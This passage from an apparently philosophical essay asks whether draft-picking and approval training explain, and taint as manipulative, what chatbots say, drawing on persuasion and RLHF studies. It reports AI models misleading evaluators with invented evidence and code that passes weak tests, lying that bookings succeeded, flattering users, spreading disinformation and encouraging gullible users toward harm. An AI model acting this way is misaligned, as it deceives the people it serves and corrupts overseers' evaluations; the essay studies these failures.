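A defender of Sober can accept all this about cumulative selection and still hold the negative view. However many rounds of selection there were, a different history would have produced different animals rather than the same animals with different traits. This argument assumes *origin essentialism*, the view that an organism couldn't have had different parents. If you could have been born to other parents, selection might explain your traits by explaining who your parents were.

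Critics of the negative view often treat this assumption as a weakness. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, replies that these critics need a theory of identity too. Helgeson imagines someone who says, "If I had died in my sleep, I would have arrived at work at 9:30," and points to footage of a colleague, Charlotte, coming through the door. The claim is absurd because Charlotte is somebody else. Anyone who says that *you* would have had different traits if selection had gone differently must likewise explain why the person with those traits would be you.

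If we treat each message as an organism, Sober's reasoning implies that neither training nor searching among drafts explains what the message says. On this view, if raters had preferred blunt answers, the reader would have received a different message, not the same message with different words.

For messages, though, this conclusion can follow merely from how we identify them. If a message is identified by its text, it couldn't have said anything else, whoever wrote it. On that view, even if a con artist spent a week choosing every word of a letter, those choices wouldn't explain why the letter says what it does. People who ask why a message says something must be identifying it in some other way.

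| What makes it the same message | Could picking the most persuasive draft explain its content? | Could training explain its content? |
|---|---|---|
| Having the same text | No | No |
| Coming from the same act of writing, such as the seventh draft | No | Yes |
| Being the reply that this reader receives | Yes | Yes |

The seventh draft might have been blunter if raters had liked bluntness, but the judge couldn't have changed it. This assumes that a model trained on different ratings would still be the same model, which is easier to accept than the matching claim about animals because both versions would come from one reference model. Helgeson suggests that we rely on this kind of continuity when we say that someone might have finished a race if they had trained harder.

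Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then wonders "Why did it tell me that?" is probably asking about the reply they received. A different judge could have made that reply mention the risk of eviction, so in this sense search can explain content as well as training can.

### Birch's objection to Sober's test

Birch accepts origin essentialism for the sake of argument. He instead disputes Sober's assumption that selection helps explain why an animal has G rather than B only if the animal would have had B if selection had favoured B.

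Suppose you are stuck in London instead of reaching Paris, because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers are on strike. Removing either problem alone wouldn't have got you to Paris, so neither passes Sober's test. Yet both help explain why you are still in London. Birch gives a similar example of a dark moth with dark parents, in a place where pale moths die before they can breed. If its parents had carried the gene for paleness, this moth wouldn't have been pale, because it would never have existed. The test therefore absurdly implies that the parents' genes don't help explain the moth's colour.

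As an alternative, Birch uses a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We imagine the most plausible way the other outcome could have happened, then look at what would have had to be different. For a particular bat to have feathers instead of fur, its ancestors would have had to pass through intermediate forms that selection would have eliminated. Selection therefore helps explain why the bat has fur, because it would have had to be different for the bat to have feathers.

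Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends Sober. The question of why a moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists. Given that it exists, pale parents would have made it pale, so the parents' genes pass Sober's test after all. Selection affects only whether there is such a moth. Witteveen compares this to a woman who only dates people with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why her current partner, Thom, does.

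This seems a good answer to Birch about moths. It is weaker when applied to the reply a reader receives, because the software would have sent some reply whatever the judge preferred. So we can take the reply's existence for granted and still ask how the judge affected its content.

Strevens's procedure gives a sensible result for search when applied to that reply. In the earlier eviction example, for the reader to have heard about the risk, either all sixteen drafts would have had to mention it, which was very unlikely, or the judge would have had to stop preferring drafts that left it out. A change in the judge is more plausible, so the judge's preference helps explain the omission.

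The procedure works less well for training. In the worked example, the trained model still wrote plain replies 41% of the time, so the most plausible way for someone who got a persuasive reply to have got a plain one is a different random draw. That would require no change to the training, so the procedure implies that training doesn't help explain why the reply was persuasive.

The procedure, at least as Birch states it, is too strict for causes that work by changing the odds. Most smokers never get lung cancer, so the most plausible story in which a particular patient stayed healthy may be one in which they smoked and were lucky. Smoking still helps explain the cancer. The difference view assesses such causes better, because it compares the odds with and without training.

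### Is training a kind of selection?

Natural selection acts on populations of organisms that reproduce. Training adjusts one model in *gradient steps*, which are small changes to its numerical settings, calculated to improve its score. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection but notes the crucial difference that mutations are random, whereas training moves the settings in a direction that should improve the result.

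The lack of a population may not matter. Arthur argues that cumulative selection requires only random variation, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity for improvements to build up. You could win Neander's lottery with a single ticket if you could keep the right numbers and redraw the wrong ones. Arthur's examples include neural networks, and language models are neural networks. In RLHF, the random variation is in the practice replies, which the model samples by chance, and the update then depends on which ones scored well.

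*Learning and Selection* (2008) compares several kinds of learning with natural selection. The closest match is a pigeon that gets food whenever it pecks a button. The pigeon first pecks the button by accident, while trying all sorts of things, and gradually pecks it more often. The paper contrasts true selection with waves on a beach, which grind down soft rocks and leave hard ones. The waves sort the rocks, but no rock is hard because earlier rocks survived by being hard. Approval training is more like the pigeon's learning, and picking one of sixteen finished drafts is more like the waves' sorting of rocks.

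Even so, the loan paragraph isn't a descendant of any practice reply. *Learning and Selection* proposes that a later thing is a copy of an earlier one only if the earlier one caused it to exist and the later one would have lacked some property they share had the earlier one lacked it. Removing one well-liked practice reply would hardly change how the model writes, because many others pushed it in the same direction.

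It is simpler to think of the model as a pupil. Rewards changed the behaviour of a pigeon that already existed, and ratings change an existing model in much the same way. Training is much more like the lessons that taught Sam to read, in Sober's example, than like the entrance test. Sober has no reason to deny that those lessons explain Sam's reading. This difference from natural selection makes it easier to agree with Sober about giraffes and still think that approval training helps explain what a chatbot writes.

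Philosophers also disagree about whether training is the kind of selection that gives things functions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that training on human preferences can give a model functions that concern the outside world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement for a history of selection. This disagreement matters for the version of the inheritance view that relies on derived functions, but not for Pepp and colleagues' condition.

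### Does a deeper explanation mean more manipulation?

Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation doesn't require selection to explain every word. Helgeson suggests that many of Sober's opponents really care about why an animal has a trait at all, rather than why it has that trait instead of another. The condition seems to depend on a similarly broad question. Sober agrees that selection can explain why something is present. If the judge can tell which drafts persuade people, the second reader received that draft partly because such drafts persuade people, even though the judge wrote none of it.

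Training explains more of a message's content than picking a draft does, but that does not show that training is more manipulative. Suppose one charity collects sixteen appeal letters and sends the one it expects to raise the most money. Another employs a writer who has learned over the years which openings bring in donations. Both letters open with a crying child. Donors' past reactions explain why the writer chose that opening, whereas the first charity's choice explains only why it sent a letter that had it. If both letters play on guilt to stop people thinking about where their money will go, it is hard to see why the writer's would be either worse or better. The message-choice view implies that it would be better, because it treats everything the writer learned from donors as mere background.

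## Experiments that compare training for persuasion with picking the most persuasive draft

Hackenburg and colleagues made a comparison like the one between the two imaginary charities, but with real people, in a study that *Science* published in December 2025. They trained some models to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds, and for others they used software that picked the most persuasive of several drafts. They also included models with neither method, unlike the Zurich experiment, which couldn't isolate the effect of picking because every condition used it.

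### Four versions of the same model

The comparison was part of the second of three experiments, which together had 76,977 participants in the UK. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. One group then chatted with a model that argued for the position, while a control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work. Both groups then rated the position again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

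The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, in four versions each. Nearly 20,000 people each talked to one version.

| Version | Effect, small Llama | Effect, large Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Picking the best of 12 drafts at each turn | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

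Across both sizes, picking added 2.32 points. SFT added 0.26 points, which can't be distinguished from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69). Neither method clearly made the other more or less effective.

A model with web search checked the factual claims in the conversations. Picking the most persuasive draft lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it by 4.89.

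The inheritance view implies that everything the SFT version wrote is tainted, because the researchers chose its training examples for their effect on people. Yet the SFT version persuaded people about as much as the version without that training, and more of its claims were true. A defender of the inheritance view can reply that taint was never meant to imply harm. Still, that view wouldn't help a reader decide which version to be wary of, while the message-choice view would correctly identify it.

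### What the study calls "post-training"

Hackenburg and colleagues call both methods "post-training", which they define as any training or adaptation after pretraining. But picking trains only the judge and doesn't change the model that writes the drafts. They report in their abstract that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, which matches the small Llama's improvement from picking alone, from 5.93 to 8.97. The 51% figure is therefore probably evidence about picking rather than about what training does to a model.

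The judge was also a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a far more capable model than the small Llama. When the judge picked among its drafts, the small Llama persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o did on its own (8.97 points against 8.55). Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o being better at predicting what persuades people, and a small Llama judging its own drafts might have gained less.

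The researchers also told every model to persuade, which is why the Llama models moved people by 7.3 points on average even without persuasion training or picking. That is about three times what picking added. Across the three experiments, models told to provide plenty of facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. This difference is about as large as the gain from picking the most persuasive of twelve drafts at each turn.

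None of the three views would count a message as tainted because of such an instruction, since an instruction neither ranks drafts by their expected effect nor rewards a model for how people reacted. But the instruction is part of why the message exists. It also matters on Klenk's criterion, because an operator who writes "be as persuasive as you can" has given the model an aim other than revealing reasons. A causal-history account limited to selection therefore leaves out one of the simplest ways to make a chatbot manipulative.

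### Why imitating successful conversations did so little

Hackenburg and colleagues built the SFT examples from conversations in their first experiment, leaving out those with the least persuasive models. They predicted each remaining participant's final rating from their initial rating and facts such as age and party. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction, which left about 9,000 for training.

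One person's change of mind is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was. Somebody might move fifteen points because the model argued well, or because they had never thought about the issue and would have moved after talking to anyone. So many of the chosen conversations were probably no more persuasive than the ones left out. The reward model had an advantage because it was trained on far more conversations, including unsuccessful ones, and could learn how the successful ones differed.

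The gain in accuracy probably has little to do with persuasion. The examples came from the stronger models in the first experiment, so the Llama models were learning to write like more accurate models. To find out whether choosing examples by their success had any effect, the researchers would have needed to train another version on a random sample of the stronger models' conversations, which is the kind of baseline the difference view requires.

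The SFT version was trained on other models' past conversations, not on the drafts that the judge picked from Llama's own output. The result therefore doesn't show whether developers could train a model to match the search. Finding out would require training Llama on the judge's choices, or using reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and then testing the trained model on people.

### When the drafts are all alike

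Picking helped much less when the drafts came from models that companies had already trained extensively, including several versions of GPT and xAI's Grok 3. It added an average of 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the judge has less to choose between.

The arithmetic of best-of-n supports this. If the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts averages 1.63 standard deviations above a typical draft, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Going from 12 drafts to 20 increases the gain from picking the best draft by about 15%, whereas halving the spread of the scores halves that gain. This also fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning left a model with far fewer ways to begin a solution.

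The results for individual models are imprecise, but they don't look as if these models were already close to the limit of how far a conversation can move people. In the third experiment, where the software picked from 20 drafts, GPT-4.5 went from 10.51 points to 11.78. An older GPT-4o that started lower, at 8.62, gained only 0.27.

These results also reveal a weakness in applying the difference view to exact wordings. By the earlier calculation, picking the best of 12 drafts at every turn of a seven-turn conversation typically makes the exact wording about 60,000 times as likely, whichever model wrote the drafts, as long as no two are identical. In the second experiment, this same factor went with a gain of 2.32 points for the Llama models and a change of −0.08 for the companies' models. If all twelve drafts put equal pressure on the reader to refuse the loan, picking one of them leaves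 that pressure unchanged. The ratio for an exact wording is therefore a poor guide to how much selection changed a message's effect on people, which is another reason to compare features of messages instead.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

Training can have a large effect on persuasion, even though this SFT didn't. The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, or 3.15 excluding the conversations that used picking. Its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

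Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, since the two versions are thought to be the same size. They couldn't see what that training rewarded, which might have been users' approval or fuller answers that happened to be more persuasive. The thumbs-up reward described earlier doesn't seem to be the cause, because OpenAI released the update trained with it in April 2025, after this version.

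A single unselected reply from the March version moved people by 11.76 points, while a reply picked from 20 of the August version's drafts moved them by only 8.89. On the message-choice view, only the August reply is tainted. If we care about selection because of its effect on readers, that ranks the two replies in the wrong order.

The difference view could do better, but applying it requires knowing how much selection for effect changed the messages, and we know only how much training as a whole changed them. If OpenAI rewarded detailed answers for being useful, and detail also persuades people, then the extra persuasiveness was a side effect and Pepp and colleagues' condition may not be met. If the company rewarded detail because users responded to it, the condition is much closer to being met.

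### Reinforcement learning on simulated people

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested training for persuasion more directly. It used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade people in conversations of several turns. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince a critical-care doctor to give up a treatment protocol that he helped invent.

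The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that had only been given instructions, won it in 25.8%. Every persuader had the same instructions, so the trained model's advantage over its own untrained version came from training.

However, another language model, Qwen3-14B, played the doctor and all the other characters, so the experiment didn't test persuasion of people. Qwen3-14B had a hidden personality and a list of rules for deciding when to give in. The trained model also did well against characters played by two models it hadn't encountered in training, with acceptance rates of 45% and 75%, so it hadn't just learned Qwen3-14B's quirks. People may still respond differently, since the language models in Chen, Chen and Li's experiment were wrong more than 40% of the time about which replies had changed real Reddit users' minds.

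Liu and colleagues rewarded the persuader most for full acceptance, and also for its strategy, which a judging model scored. After each turn, they asked the character three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the persuader had understood its worries and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The persuader earned more if "yes" had become more likely. When the researchers rewarded only these answers, the characters often accepted the proposal with conditions, but full acceptance was 19.2%. Rewarding a good impression is closer to training on approval than rewarding acceptance is, and in this simulation it didn't teach the model to get a commitment.

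Suppose a company used the trained model to advise real people about loans. On the inheritance view, all its advice would be tainted. But Pepp and colleagues' condition depends on effects on people relevantly like the reader, and this model had practised only on simulated people. These may be similar enough if they react as real people do. Otherwise, the model's messages may not meet the condition, even though the developer trained it to persuade, because real people's reactions don't explain the messages.

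The characters' rules also affect what this training could select for. The characters had to end the conversation if the persuader kept repeating points or applying emotional pressure, and they could accept only once every serious concern was resolved. The trained model opened about 80% of conversations by asking what the character was worried about, then moved on to detailed plans, as a good adviser might. But the reward didn't depend on whether the persuader's claims were true, and a simulated doctor can't look up a clinical trial that the persuader cites.

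### Imitation that did work

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested a model's persuasiveness on 835 American readers and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased it. They started with a small Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on arguments from a persuasion study by Anthropic, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more.

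Participants gave their opinions on ten political questions before and after reading texts about them. Training on the arguments increased the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Training on the pairs brought it to 0.185, which was not a significant improvement.

The two kinds of SFT had different starting points, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of the Llama result. Hackenburg and colleagues began with a model tuned for ordinary conversation and told to persuade, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues began with one trained to imitate conspiracy websites. Any training on well-made arguments might have helped the second model. It wasn't tested before the conspiracy training, so we can't tell how much of the gain was recovery of persuasiveness it had lost in that training.

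It is also unclear whether SFT, the stage that helped, used arguments selected for their effect on readers. The researchers describe using the claims and arguments for SFT, but mention how well the arguments had worked only when they explain how they built the pairs. If they used all the arguments for SFT, the model learned to write like people and programs that were trying to persuade, whether or not they had succeeded, and readers' reactions affected only the training on pairs. That training made no clear difference, perhaps because the model had little left to learn from pairs built from the same arguments.

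Another reason for caution about this study is that GPT-4's texts changed readers' opinions no more than neutral texts did, even though the researchers had prompted the model to be persuasive and given it each reader's profile. By contrast, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment.

### Is a more persuasive model more manipulative?

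All these experiments measured how far people, or simulated people, changed their minds. Good arguments also change minds, so a gain in persuasion isn't in itself manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Telling them to use stories worked no better than the basic instruction, and telling them to appeal to people's moral values worked worse. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

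That could be people responding sensibly to reasons, provided the claims are true. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and method, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told the large Llama to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Even so, a model that piles up claims without regard to their truth may well be manipulative by Klenk's criterion, since the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why it makes them.

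Picking had a similar side effect on the Llama models. The drafts the judge picked contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, and participants rated those conversations as more informative, but a smaller share of the claims was accurate. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that picking added. The rest might have come from clearer arguments or from pressure. The fact-checking couldn't distinguish these, because a message can make someone feel guilty without containing a false claim.

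In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro talk to people about public policy, investments and health supplements. They then used a judging model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under one set of instructions and 8.8% under another.

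In both conditions, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. For the 30.3% figure, they also told it to use manipulative cues. For the 8.8% figure, they didn't mention the cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. So 8.8% is the rate at which Gemini manipulates people when someone has secretly asked it to push them in one direction under those restrictions, not the rate when people simply ask it for advice.

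The extra cues didn't clearly change more minds. In the policy conversations, both versions changed more minds than one-sided information cards did, but the version with over three times as many cues did not do significantly better than the other. That version did have some advantage on investments and supplements, where the researchers hadn't counted cues. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind could have come from honest arguments as well as manipulative ones.

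Gemini's training was the same in both conditions and only the instruction changed, so training can't explain the difference between 30.3% and 8.8%. On the inheritance view, all the replies are equally tainted. On the message-choice view, the objection is to ranking drafts, which happened in neither condition. Training on people's ratings may be partly responsible for the cues that remained when nobody asked for them, but pretraining on human arguments could also have produced them. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to give the same hidden goals to a version of Gemini that hadn't yet been trained on ratings.

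## What training on approval and engagement does to individual messages

Companies train most chat models on approval, not persuasion. Studies comparing models before and after this training have found large effects, spread very unevenly across messages.

### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes a model better at convincing people when it is wrong. They trained two kinds of model, each with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

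A reward model scored the answers. One version was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was similar to how their evaluators worked, since evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

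Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which version of the model had written each answer or program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
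|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by the task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Answers, judged by the Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong. Approval rose even though accuracy barely improved. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval.

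Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently. In one case, evaluators noticed that the earlier version began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed those tests.

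In this experiment, evaluators approve of an answer to a factual question only if they believe it, so rewarding their approval comes close to rewarding persuasion. If the model invents a statistic partly because such statistics convinced earlier evaluators, the answer meets Pepp and colleagues' condition. An invented statistic is also a poor basis for reasoning.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors with the trained model. The prompts contained no information about who would judge the output, so training could favour only what worked on evaluators in general.

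### When only a few users reward bad advice

A chatbot often has some information about the person who will rate its reply, because that person wrote the question. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how training affects a model's use of such information. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

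In each round of training, the model talked to many simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They then updated the model to make replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user gave high ratings for encouragement to give in, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still advised the others appropriately.

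The model could tell gameable users from others because each prompt included some background about the user. For gameable users, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write details implying that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. For the others, the details implied independence. The prompts didn't label which users to target. Encouragement earned high ratings when the background suggested a gullible or dependent user and low ratings when it suggested an independent one, and training strengthened that pattern. The trained model gave very different replies to two prompts that differed only in these traits. The researchers got similar results without telling the model that these users were gullible, so the cue didn't have to be gullibility.

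The earlier equation for the best policy under RLHF gives a reason to expect this. A reply's log ratio depends on the rewards available for that prompt, not on how many other people send similar prompts. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore reach the optimum for gullible and independent users at once. Williams and colleagues used a different algorithm, and a rare group must be large enough for training to find the pattern, but 2% was enough in their experiments.

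Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a risky decision, and 200 of them are gameable. Before training, the model encourages 1% of people in each group, or 100 people in total. After training, it encourages 90% of the gameable users and still 1% of the others.

| Group | People | Encouraged before training | Encouraged after training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable | 200 | 2 | 180 | 90 |
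| Others | 9,800 | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 278 | 2.8 |

An auditor who read 100 replies at random would expect to find about three bad ones instead of one, and could easily miss the difference. In the real experiment, the model trained with 2% gameable users also scored no differently from the original on three standard tests, two of sycophancy and one of toxicity.

On the inheritance view, the sound advice given to independent users is as tainted as the encouragement, because those users had rewarded it with their approval. The difference view does better because its ratio is always calculated for a reply to a particular prompt. The encouragement also closely fits Pepp and colleagues' condition, since the model gives it as a result of similar replies winning over people with similar traits.

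These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. Real gullible people might not reward such replies, and might not reveal that they are gullible. But people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and some chatbots remember it between conversations.

### Approval as a reason to change somebody's mind

In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

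This closely resembles the drafts that left out the risk of eviction, although nobody had rewarded persuasion. Changing the user's decision was a way to get better ratings later. The researchers admit that harmful choices wouldn't realistically turn out so pleasantly for everyone. But given what happened with the 2%, they suspect a model could learn to encourage only the people likely to enjoy the first cigarette.

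In a third setting, a booking tool always failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from taking the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The effect was concentrated on failed bookings, where the model could lie to any user.

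Removing the worst conversations from the training data helped only partly. When a judging model removed conversations it rated as harmful, the booking model stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers also mixed in standard safety examples. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the therapy model's behaviour improved little, though its scores on the standard tests improved.

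### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025. Its new version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other updates, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

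Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." The request made clear what kind of reply would please the user, as the background details did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. People who asked the same model for something simple, such as converting ounces to grams, presumably noticed no change.

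Approval also helped the model pass its final checks. The small group of users who tried it before launch liked it, and OpenAI's other tests looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. For a short time, people were talking to the same trained model under new instructions, and OpenAI says those instructions removed much of the harm.

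In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the model. It also planned an optional early trial for people willing to give direct feedback.

The sycophancy in GPT‑4o is better evidence than a simulation would be that training on approval can go wrong with real people, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that each may have contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the model was sycophantic. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a problem that affected one in a thousand of them could have reached half a million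 people.

### Longer conversations and more clicks

Engagement signals can greatly change users' behaviour while barely changing what happens after any single message. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, Irvine and colleagues found that ranking drafts by predicted engagement made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each reply, so that conversations last ten replies on average. Ranking would make conversations 70% longer by lowering that chance only to about 5.9%. The user would then stay after about 94 of every 100 replies instead of 90. Most people who stayed after a given reply would have stayed without the ranking.

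Chai's early system did not change the model itself, but Meta has since trained a model on people's clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often run the same advertisement with several texts, keeping the picture and audience the same. The researchers used these cases to train a reward model to predict which of two texts would get more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama more likely to produce high-scoring texts, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the reference model.

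A ten-week test in early 2024 with nearly 35,000 American advertisers compared AdLlama with a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view.

In both groups, advertisers chose which suggestions to use, up to a limit of five texts, and could edit them. Meta's delivery system then favoured the texts that performed best. The experiment therefore varied the training but kept the method of picking the same. The separation isn't perfect, because advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which gave the delivery system more to choose from. On the message-choice view, this picking may taint both groups' advertisements, but the view implies nothing further about the extra clicks that came from training.

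A click also doesn't show whether a text informed or misled the reader. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at honesty directly. They had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidate biographies, and social media posts from real news articles. A model wrote two messages from each source, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. They then trained the model to imitate the message that the majority chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what these simulated people had thought of the messages.

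GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and events. These are the shares it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
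| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, so more than 95% of its posts still passed the disinformation check. Llama's rate fell under the same training, although the simulated audience slightly preferred its new posts to its old ones. A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether a model will become more or less honest, let alone whether a particular post is false.

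Some of the false details were small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The models had been told to stay truthful, but a specific detail sounds more convincing than a vague one.

People shared some of the simulated audience's tastes. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's 56.2% of the time. Misrepresentation rose by only about a third of a percentage point, so it can explain very little of that preference. Training must have mostly added something else, perhaps livelier writing.

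### Training that works only in some places

Training meant to improve a model's behaviour can also work unevenly. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training against flattery might therefore work when someone asks for comments on a poem but fail when they ask about a loan.

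There is also evidence that such training can carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

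These results are compatible because how far a change in behavior carries over to new settings depends on the training and on which settings researchers test. The models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly in related settings they hadn't been trained on, but looked normal on the standard tests. A good score on a new test is therefore reassuring mainly about prompts like those in the test. A test for targeted flattery would have to include people who seem likely to reward it.

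### From a rate to one message

Across the three versions of Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval training made evaluators 1.5 to 1.6 times as likely to accept a wrong output. By Tian and Pearl's formula, training accounts for at least 33% to 38% of the wrong outputs that evaluators accepted from trained models. These ratios fall short of the courts' doubling test. For Qwen's false posts, the ratio is 2.9, so training accounts for at least 65% of them. These percentages don't show which of the mistakes or posts training caused.

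An average can also be badly wrong about a particular reader. In the example with 10,000 people, training raised the number who got encouragement from 100 to 278, so it accounts for at least 64% of the encouraging replies. But for a gameable user who got encouragement, the figure is at least 99%, while for an independent user the rates give no evidence that training was responsible.

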